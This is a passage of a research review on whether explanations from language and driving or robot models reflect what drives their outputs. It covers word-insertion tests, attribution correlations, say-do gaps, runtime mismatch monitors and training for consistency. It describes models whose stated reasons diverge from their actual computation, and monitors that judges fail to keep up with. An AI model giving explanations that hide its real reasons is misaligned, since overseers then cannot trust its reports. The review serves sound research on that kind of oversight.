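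This result rests on only 21 cases, but it is the opposite of the one on CIFAR-10, where predictions that disagreed with their concepts were wrong about half the time. The training probably explains the difference. The reward here improved the answers but, unlike the shared labels on CIFAR-10, did not train the explanations to agree with them.

Agreement can also accompany wrong answers. Lee and colleagues trained another version on explanations that larger models had written for the correct answers. The share of explanations that supported the model's answer rose from 90% without training to 99%, and balanced accuracy rose from 52–62% to 73–76%. But the remaining errors became harder to spot. The share of wrong answers with an explanation that supported the answer and, according to the judge, fit the image rose from 40–65% to 74–81%.

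### Contradictions across inputs and the word-insertion test

An explanation can entail a correct answer and still be unfaithful if something else produced the answer. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) provided early evidence that checking outputs one at a time misses problems. The model it tested decided whether one sentence follows from another. For two questions about the same snowboarder, the model gave the explanations "Snowboarding is done outside" and "Snowboarding is not done outside". Starting from 9,824 test cases, an automatic search found 540 different pairs of contradictory explanations, about 443 of them with realistic inputs.

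This model predicted its answer from the explanation alone, so each output could look consistent by itself. Camburu and colleagues point out that a pair of contradictory explanations doesn't show whether an explanation was unfaithful or the model reasoned differently in the two cases.

Later tests change the input on purpose. In the counterfactual test that Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, a program does the following:

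1. Record the model's prediction.
2. Insert one adjective or adverb into the input.
3. Get a new prediction and explanation.
4. If the prediction has changed, check whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

The score is the share of prediction-changing words that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by copying the whole input into every explanation, which tells the reader nothing about which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, fix this by also counting words that didn't change the prediction. Their score is the correlation between two yes/no facts, whether the word changed the prediction and whether the explanation mentions it:

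φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁ · n₀ · m₁ · m₀).

Here n₁₁ counts the words that changed the prediction and appear in the explanation, n₁₀ those that changed it but don't appear, n₀₁ those that appear but didn't change it, and n₀₀ the rest. The totals are n₁ for words that changed the prediction, n₀ for words that didn't, m₁ for words that appear in the explanation, and m₀ for words that don't.

Suppose a program inserts 1,000 words, of which 100 change the prediction:

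| Explanations | Important words mentioned | Unimportant words mentioned | Original score | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| long | 90 of 100 | 630 of 900 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| copy of the input | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 1.00 | undefined |

Long explanations do better on the original score but worse on φ, because they mention most words whether or not those words mattered to the prediction. The correlation is undefined for an explanation that copies the full input, because it mentions every word.

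Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. Larger models were more faithful by this measure. Training to follow instructions made no consistent difference to faithfulness. Models with that training mostly differed in how much they wrote, and longer explanations mentioned more of both the important and the unimportant words.

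The test has several limitations. It misses synonyms, and it counts "the word 'quickly' is irrelevant" as a mention of "quickly". It also doesn't check whether the explanation supports the prediction. If the input already contains one sufficient reason, adding another won't change the prediction, even if the model uses both.

Siegel and colleagues raise a deeper problem with the test. Models that imitated human explanations did about as well on it as models that wrote their own. If people and models solve these tasks in similar ways, a model can mention the right words because a person would, even if its explanation doesn't describe its own computation. The test would then give explanations too much credit in the cases that matter most for safety, where the model's real reasons differ from those a person would expect.

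Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on images. They edited each image to weaken the evidence that the explanation cited and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. Confidence fell in 75% of cases without training. After training on written explanations, it fell in 66% of cases, compared with an average of 49% for edits unrelated to the explanation. On average, the training made explanations agree with the answers more often but weakened the link between the cited evidence and the answer. One of the four models, Gemma, improved on both.

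Zhao and Daumé measured faithfulness by how much the explanations helped a student model predict the first model's answers. The student learned from 10 or 20 examples. Its F1 was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher with explanations written after preference training than with those written before it. This is modest evidence of faithfulness because the first model was nearly always right, so an accurate description of fake reviews would help the student even if the first model had used other clues.

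### The words behind the answer and the words behind the explanation

A more direct comparison comes from Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They used attribution methods, which estimate how much each word of the input contributed to an output. For each question, they ranked the words by their contribution to the answer and again by their contribution to the explanation. Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings:

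ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of words and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of word i. If four words rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for the answer and 2, 1, 4, 3 for the explanation, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.6. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

Admoni and colleagues applied this to two Llama models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, with about 428,000 explanations in all. With LIME, which changes parts of the input and measures the effect, the average correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22. With integrated gradients, which measures the network's sensitivity to each word, it was between 0.39 and 0.46. Some of the mismatch between explanation and answer may be harmless, since a long explanation draws on more of the question than a short answer does.

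An explanation can support the model's answer well without citing the evidence the model used. For example, a model might classify a review as deceptive because of its exclamation marks but give a lack of detail as the reason. If a lack of detail does suggest a fake review, the explanation can still get a high weight-of-evidence score. Admoni and colleagues make this point about Zhao and Daumé's measure.

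The correlation is also of little use for finding wrong answers. With LIME, its average differed by at most 0.011 between right and wrong answers.

Preference training raised the correlation slightly. For the larger Llama model on one set of commonsense questions, the LIME average rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best explanations lowered it to 0.11, which suggests the training data also needed to include bad explanations. Picking the best of five explanations from the untrained model gave a much higher average of 0.31. But this requires attributions for every candidate, and LIME used 500 altered versions of the input for each.

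The chosen explanation is also best only according to the attribution method that ranked it. LIME and integrated gradients agreed on the best of five explanations about 20% of the time, which is how often two random choices would agree. Gains from preference training mostly disappeared when Admoni and colleagues measured them with a different attribution method from the one used in training.

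## Checking stated decisions against motion in cars and robots

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and language and outputs both text and motion. A driving model might write "slow down for the red light" and then output a trajectory, a list of positions (waypoints) for the car to reach over the next few seconds. A model that controls a robot arm might write "pick up the soup" and output a series of small arm and gripper movements.

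Before a program can check motion against a table of reasons and actions, it has to translate the list of coordinates into a decision. How it does this affects how much disagreement it finds.

### Translating a trajectory into a decision

*Commit2Drive*, published in November 2026, presents a driving model that states one of four speed decisions and then plans three seconds of motion. Its translation rule compares the current speed v₀ with the end speed v, which is the average speed over the last half-second of the plan. A program goes through these tests in order and stops at the first one that fits:

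1. STOP if v is below 0.5 m/s.
2. SLOW if v is more than 1 m/s below v₀.
3. ACCEL if v is more than 1 m/s above v₀.
4. KEEP otherwise.

For a car that starts at 8 m/s, an end speed of 0.3 m/s counts as STOP, 6.5 m/s as SLOW and 8.6 m/s as KEEP. STOP must be checked before SLOW because a car that brakes to a standstill meets both conditions.

The say-do gap is the share of moments at which the stated decision differs from the planned motion:

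(1/N) Σ_t 1[Φ(a_t) ≠ d_t],

where N is the number of logged frames, d_t is the decision stated at frame t, a_t is the planned trajectory and Φ is the translation rule.

Fixed thresholds create borderline cases. If a car brakes gently from 8 m/s at 0.4 m/s², its end speed over three seconds is 6.9 m/s, which counts as SLOW. If the program reads only the first 2.5 seconds of the same plan, the end speed is 7.1 m/s, which counts as KEEP. This affects the published say-do gap of Commit2Drive, which is 1.8% over 2.5 seconds, the longest period that all the compared models plan, and 0% over the three seconds used in its training.

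The measured gap also depends on how the text is translated into actions. MindDrive, an earlier model on which Commit2Drive builds, outputs one of seven phrases. Three of them are to maintain a slow, moderate or fast speed, and the comparison counts all three as KEEP. But if the phrase is "maintain moderate speed" and the car is moving at 3 m/s, it may be accelerating only to reach a moderate speed. MindDrive combined one of these three phrases with a plan to accelerate on 15,360 of its 24,317 logged frames, so a more lenient translation might considerably shrink its say-do gap of 83.5%.

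A gap can also look small by chance. If a model with two options states the first on 90% of frames and independently plans the first on 90% of frames, its statements and plans differ on only 18% of frames. *Commit2Drive* corrects for this by dividing the gap by the one that unrelated outputs would produce. For the choice of whether to yield (STOP or SLOW) or not, MindDrive has a gap of 19.8% and ORION, another driving model, has 23.8%. The corrected gaps are 0.84 and 0.97, where 1 means that the text and the motion agree no more often than chance.

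### Selecting the motion that fits the plan

One way to make text and motion agree is to keep the text and look for a motion that fits it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, did this for a simulated robot arm that performs household tasks such as putting soup and butter in a basket:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It samples ten different action sequences for that step.
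3. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence.
4. GPT-4o compares images from before and after the sequence with the written step, and answers yes or no.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that gets a yes.

Unlike joint decoding, this method never changes the stated decision, so it depends on the plan being right. In one experiment, the plans were always right on familiar tasks, where most failures came from the movements. The table gives the share of tasks completed with and without selection, averaged over 50 trials per task.

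| Test | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, small training set | 92% | 96% |
| Familiar tasks, medium training set | 86% | 94% |
| Familiar tasks, large training set | 89% | 97% |
| New combinations, small training set | 18% | 16% |
| New combinations, medium training set | 23% | 26% |
| New combinations, large training set | 38% | 53% |
| New camera angle and background | 25% | 45% |

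Selection helped most when the model often failed but sometimes succeeded. With the small training set, the model could rarely perform the new combinations, so there was seldom a good sequence to select.

These success rates probably overstate what a physical robot would achieve. The simulator that predicted the outcomes was a copy of the one used for the test, so its predictions were essentially perfect. Once GPT-4o accepted a sequence, the program moved every copy to the state that sequence had reached. In effect, the robot could try a movement several times and keep a successful attempt. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, and errors in that model could make a bad movement look good.

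The average computing time per step rose from 147 milliseconds with one sample to 347 with ten. Each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds, so some steps took far longer than the average. A robot arm can pause that long between steps of a task, but a car in traffic can't. GPT-4o also saw only the start and end of each movement. For a car, the path in between matters just as much, since a lane change that ends in the correct lane may have cut off a cyclist.

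### Flagging mismatches while driving

A monitor checks the stated decision against the planned motion and raises an alarm when they disagree, so the car can reject the plan. It changes neither output. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested monitors on Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia that writes a sentence and plans 6.4 seconds of motion. The researchers collected 150 pairs of sentences and trajectories from simulated drives.

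Yu and colleagues first checked whether each sentence was true to the scene, safe to follow and logical. Only 100 of the 150 sentences met all three conditions, and 43 of the other 50 misdescribed the scene. Of the 52 sentences about following the car ahead, 40 passed, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes did. They tested the monitors on the 100 sentences that passed, because when a sentence is false or dangerous, a trajectory that departs from it may be better than one that follows it. Human annotators judged that the trajectory did not do what the sentence described in 26 of these 100 sentence-trajectory pairs.

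The simplest monitor turns the sentence and the trajectory into lists of standard manoeuvres and checks that they match. Its F1 score for detecting mismatches was 0.38. The other two monitors use a judge model to score the match from 1 to 5, and raise an alarm at 1 or 2. In one, the judge receives the sentence and the raw waypoints. In the other, it also receives the car's distance from the centre of its lane, which a program calculates from a detailed map.

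Lane position matters because the waypoints are relative to the car's starting direction. In one example, Alpamayo's explanation was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the starting direction because the road curved right. Relative to the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it, so the explanation matched the motion.

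| Judge | F1 with raw waypoints | F1 with lane position | Typical time per check, with lane position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | not measured |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, false alarms fell from 15 to 4, while the mismatches it caught rose from 18 to 21. Some of the gain may come from the instructions and examples, because Yu and colleagues also adapted those to the new information.

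The remaining errors occurred partly because judges read the text too literally. One rejected "stop" because the car was still creeping at 0.02 to 0.06 m/s, movement too slow to count under the 0.5 m/s threshold in *Commit2Drive*. Judges also struggled with "keep distance" because they had no information about the position of the car ahead.

The judges were also too slow to check every plan, because Alpamayo makes a new one every 0.1 seconds. Jev, which returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing text, was the only judge that could nearly keep up, but it was also the least accurate. DeepSeek could check about one plan in 38. That rate may be enough if a mismatch lasts for several seconds, but Yu and colleagues didn't test how often a monitor needs to check.

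**Mismatches and unsafe motion.** Of the 26 trajectories that didn't match their sentence, 7 (27%) were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did (3%). If mismatches were unrelated to safety, at least 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories would be mismatches only about once in a thousand times. The link therefore looks real, but its size is uncertain with so few cases.

The monitor was imprecise as a safety alarm. The best version flagged 25 trajectories, of which 7 were unsafe and 18 safe. A simpler check, which flagged any trajectory where the car could reach another road user within two seconds, caught 4 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and raised 33 false alarms. Yu and colleagues also found 8 unsafe trajectories among the 50 pairs with unsound sentences. The monitor isn't designed to catch those, so a car would need another check for them.

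**Strict and lenient alarms.** The cut-off for an alarm trades precision against recall, as the rules for explanation labels do. When given lane position, a lenient monitor that flagged only scores of 1 caught just 27% to 42% of the mismatches, depending on the judge, but 77% to 88% of its alarms were correct. A strict monitor that flagged every score below 5 caught at least 88% of the mismatches, but at most 46% of its alarms were correct. Yu and colleagues suggest the lenient setting for disruptive responses, such as an emergency manoeuvre, and the strict one for minor responses, such as saving the plan for later review.

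Waiting for two alarms in a row had a similar effect to a lenient cut-off. With Qwen as the judge, precision rose from 0.58 to 0.88 and recall fell from 0.88 to 0.60, so F1 barely changed.

### Training the planner to carry out every decision

Selection and monitoring both work with an already trained model. *Commit2Drive* instead changes the training so that the planned trajectory depends on the stated decision.

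A planner that receives the stated decision as input can still learn to ignore it. In ordinary training data, each scene comes with one decision and one trajectory, both from an expert driver, so the planner can learn to copy the trajectory from the scene alone. *Commit2Drive* includes a short proof of this. Let P(x, c) be any planner, where x is the scene and c is the stated decision, and let c*(x) be the expert's decision in that scene. The planner P′(x, c) = P(x, c*(x)) ignores c but gives the same output as P on every training example, so it has the same training loss.

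The remedy is to train the planner on several decisions for the same scene. Suppose the expert drives along a clear road at a steady 8 m/s. A program keeps the expert's path and changes the speed to produce three more trajectories, one that slows to 5.6 m/s, one that speeds up to 9.5 m/s and one that stops. It discards any that would hit another road user or break a traffic rule, such as accelerating towards a red light. The remaining decisions are called admissible, and there are 2.67 per frame on average. The planner now has to produce different trajectories for the same scene, and the decision is the only input that differs between them.

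The training loss penalises distance from the intended trajectory, a wrong target (such as the speed to slow to), and motion that the translation rule would map to a different decision. The last penalty includes a safety margin of 0.3 m/s. For a car at 8 m/s, SLOW requires an end speed below 7 m/s, so the penalty is zero only at 6.7 m/s or less. An end speed of 6.9 m/s would satisfy the rule but add a penalty of 0.2.

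On ten routes of Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, the trained model had a say-do gap of 1.8%. MindDrive's gap was 80.1% on the same ten routes and 83.5% over 219 routes. The table shows the results of removing parts of the method. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for traffic violations.

| Version | Say-do gap | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 2.0% | 76.5 |
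| Without the consistency losses | 8.0% | 75.6 |
| Decision passed to the planner only as an index | 15.0% | 75.2 |
| Without the additional trajectories | 25.0% | 73.6 |

The additional trajectories made the largest difference, as the proof would suggest.

The model learns the constraint in training, but nothing enforces it at inference, so the stated decision can still fail to match the planned trajectory. A final check would be easy to add, because the translation rule is a simple calculation on that trajectory. The reported results were obtained without one.

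### Forced decisions and edited reasoning

A small say-do gap doesn't prove that the stated decision controls the motion, because the model could compute each separately from the scene, like a classifier with two heads. To test this, *Commit2Drive* replaced the stated decision with a different one, left the scene unchanged and checked whether the new trajectory followed the replacement.

It did so on at least 99% of frames for each of the four decisions. MindDrive's trajectory followed a forced decision on only 27% to 30% of frames. A planner that ignored the decision would score about 25% on average, since its one trajectory always matches one of the four options. MindDrive's decision selects one of seven candidate trajectories, but on 86% of frames all seven amount to the same decision. The forced-decision result is stronger evidence against MindDrive than its say-do gap, because it doesn't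 depend on how often MindDrive's phrases match its motion in normal driving.

SimLingo is a driving model trained to follow instructions. When researchers replaced its commentary with a different decision, its trajectory followed the new decision on 32% of frames. When they explicitly instructed it to stop, slow down or speed up, it complied 94% to 100% of the time. The model can turn language into motion, but its commentary has little effect on how it drives.

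Because the planner in Commit2Drive follows whatever decision it receives, a simple safety rule can also supply the decision. In one test, rules for red lights and imminent collisions supplied the decision on 28% of steps, and the planned trajectory followed them in 7,372 of 7,375 cases. The driving score fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6, so following a rule doesn't by itself improve the driving.

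Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited whole passages of reasoning in four other driving models. One edit changes "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" to a statement that the path is clear. Any change of wording can shift a trajectory a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

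Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original),

where D is the distance between two trajectories. They found that changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras, and concluded that the text is only weakly connected to the motion.

Blanking the cameras is a demanding comparison, since a car that can't see may plan something very different. An edit with a much smaller effect could still determine whether the car stops before a crossing or on it. Models may also differ. Yu and colleagues cite another 2026 study, *VLADriveBench*, which found that reasoning influences the actions of Alpamayo 1.5, one of the four models Manalu and colleagues tested, but not those of ORION.

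### Planned motion and executed motion

The say-do gap compares a model's stated decision with its plan, not with the motion a passenger sees. On ten routes, Commit2Drive's plan differed from its stated decision on only 1.8% of frames, but the executed motion differed on 52.4%. MindDrive's executed motion differed from its stated decision on 80.2% of frames on the same routes.

The difference arises because the model keeps replanning. Suppose it outputs the decision "accelerate" with a plan to accelerate, but half a second later the car ahead brakes, and the model outputs "stop" with a plan to stop. Each decision agrees with its own plan, but the car comes to a halt within 2.5 seconds of the decision to accelerate. Such replanning can be good driving, so the goal shouldn't be a gap of zero, but 52.4% is too high for a passenger to rely on the stated decision to predict the car's motion.

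SimLingo shows the opposite pattern, with statements that differed from its plans on 49.3% of frames but from the executed motion on only 21.0%, the lowest share of any model in the comparison. Its commentary was therefore a better guide to what the car would do than its 49.3% say-do gap suggests. Engineers who want to check a plan before the car acts need a small say-do gap, but a passenger who wants to know what will happen next needs statements that match the executed motion.

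### Which side to correct

*Commit2Drive* compared MindDrive's stated decisions and trajectories with what the expert did in recorded drives, to see which output is wrong when the two disagree. They disagreed on 66.4% of the recorded frames. The statement alone was wrong in 71% of these conflicts, the trajectory alone in 13%, and both in 16%.

For MindDrive, the statement is clearly what should change when it disagrees with the trajectory. Over all the frames, the trajectory matched the expert's decision 71% of the time and the statement 33%. Rewriting every statement to fit the trajectory would therefore raise the statements' accuracy to 71%, while changing every trajectory to fit the statement would lower the driving accuracy to 33%. ORION's trajectory was also more accurate than its text, matching the expert on whether to yield 80% of the time, compared with 49% for the text.

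The poor statements probably come from poor training labels. The stated decisions that MindDrive was trained on matched the expert's motion on only 40% of frames. Later training rewarded good trajectories and largely neglected the text.

Rewriting a statement can hide a wrong action, as deleting an explanation label can. This would happen in the 13% of conflicts where only the trajectory was wrong, which make up about 9% of all frames. In one simulated drive, MindDrive's stated decision was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, but its trajectory accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last frame shown.

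To be cautious, a car could always follow the slower of its stated and planned decisions, but it would then often fail to set off from a stop, because MindDrive's most common mismatch is a statement to maintain speed with a plan to accelerate.

Whether to correct the stated decision or the motion depends on the model. The robot in *Do What You Say* usually had a good plan but moved poorly, so changing the movement made sense. A third of Alpamayo's sentences were unsound even before anyone compared them with the motion.

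### Trajectory accuracy and consistency

Training for consistency could make the driving worse if it competes with training for accuracy. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues took a model that had learned by imitating experts and trained five versions of it further, each with a different reward. One version used a critic called Pinocchio, a smaller model that checks five links: scene to description, description to reason, reason to manoeuvre, manoeuvre to trajectory, and reason to trajectory.

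The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany. The error is the average distance between the planned and expert trajectories, so lower is better. The last column requires all five links to be consistent.

| Training | Trajectory error | Trajectory fits manoeuvre | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy | 4.17 | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| Reward based on swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 73.4% | 43.9% |
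| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Reward for accuracy and consistency (Pinocchio) | 4.32 | 82.5% | 61.4% |
| Reward for reasoning that predicts the answer | 5.55 | 51.6% | 25.0% |
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 60.1% | 27.7% |

Accuracy and consistency seem to improve together at first, with a trade-off only among the best models. Training for accuracy alone raised overall consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%, and the two least accurate models were less consistent than the two most accurate. Foutter and colleagues describe a tension between accuracy and consistency because, in the top four rows, the two most accurate models were among the least consistent. Even there the trade-off was small, as the Pinocchio version gained 18 percentage points in consistency with an error about 4% higher than that of the most accurate model.

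The gain in consistency may be somewhat inflated. Pinocchio learned from the judgments of Google's Gemini, which also judged the final results, so the model may have learned to satisfy Gemini's particular standards. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link.

*Commit2Drive* found no such trade-off. In the researchers' own tests on 220 routes, its driving score was 78.5, compared with 73.2 for MindDrive, and it completed 55.9% of routes in time, compared with 46.6%. Removing any part of the method worsened both the say-do gap and the driving score. However, MindDrive's published score is 78.0, and a single run of the test varies by about one point. The safest reading is that consistency did not make the driving worse and may have improved it a little. The say-do gap of 1.8% comes from a version without the final stage of training,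 which scored 76.5.

The two studies measure different things. Foutter and colleagues measured the distance from a recorded trajectory, which penalises a reasonable manoeuvre if the expert chose a different one. The driving score comes from letting the model drive, so a mistake at one moment affects the next. A model can also get a high driving score without being consistent. SimLingo has a published score of 85.1 despite its large say-do gap, though it trained on different data.

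Foutter and colleagues argue that consistency matters most in rare situations. They edited 66 scenes to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists, then checked whether the model's reasoning and trajectory were both appropriate to the hazard. The Pinocchio version succeeded in five scenes (7.6%), and the version trained only for accuracy succeeded in three (4.5%). These counts are too small to show a real difference.

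### Correcting the reasoning before the motion

A trajectory can follow the text exactly and still be wrong because the text is wrong. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, published in October, tried to correct the reasoning while the model was still writing it. Their system, called TRUST, uses a second model that sees the same images and estimates, after each word or part of a word, whether the finished reasoning will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the probabilities of the ten most likely continuations:

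new weight of w = π(w) · exp(β(g(w) − ḡ)).

π(w) is the probability that the driving model assigns to continuation w, g(w) is the estimated log-odds that the reasoning will be correct if w comes next, ḡ is the average of g over the ten options, and β sets the strength of the correction. The driving model uses a β of 15, so if one continuation's log-odds are 0.2 higher than another's, the correction multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 20.

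On Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST's judgments matched those of the reference judge, Claude Opus 5, in 88.9% of cases. Correction raised the share of sound reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. It fixed 76.1% of the faulty passages and made 5.6% of the sound ones faulty. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stricter judge, showed a similar improvement on 100 scenes, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

The corrected reasoning sometimes changed the driving in the intended way. In one scene, the model planned to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green, although its own left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted the correct reasoning, the car slowed to a stop. In 300 difficult simulated drives, TRUST reduced the share with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%, a relative fall of 30.4%. Choosing the best of four complete passages of reasoning, which took about the same computing time, didn't reduce collisions.

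The benefit was limited to those difficult drives. Over all 888 drives, collisions fell only from 144 to 136. They fell by 14 in the difficult group, so they rose by 6 in the rest, which may be chance. TRUST also made the model take about 81% longer to run, a serious drawback for a car that has to react quickly.

On a robot arm controlled by a model called DeepThinkVLA, more accurate reasoning didn't lead to more completed tasks. TRUST raised the accuracy of statements about whether the robot was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the share of tasks completed went from 78.9% to 78.3%. Without correction, only 9.0% of the robot's stated intentions to grasp or release something led to the matching finger movement. In 14.9% of cases the fingers moved the opposite way, and in the rest they barely moved. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since a robot can state that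 it will grasp a pot while its arm is still moving toward it.

Karnik and colleagues then replaced the robot's reasoning in 100 trials. The robot completed 86% of the tasks with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning, and none of the differences was statistically significant.
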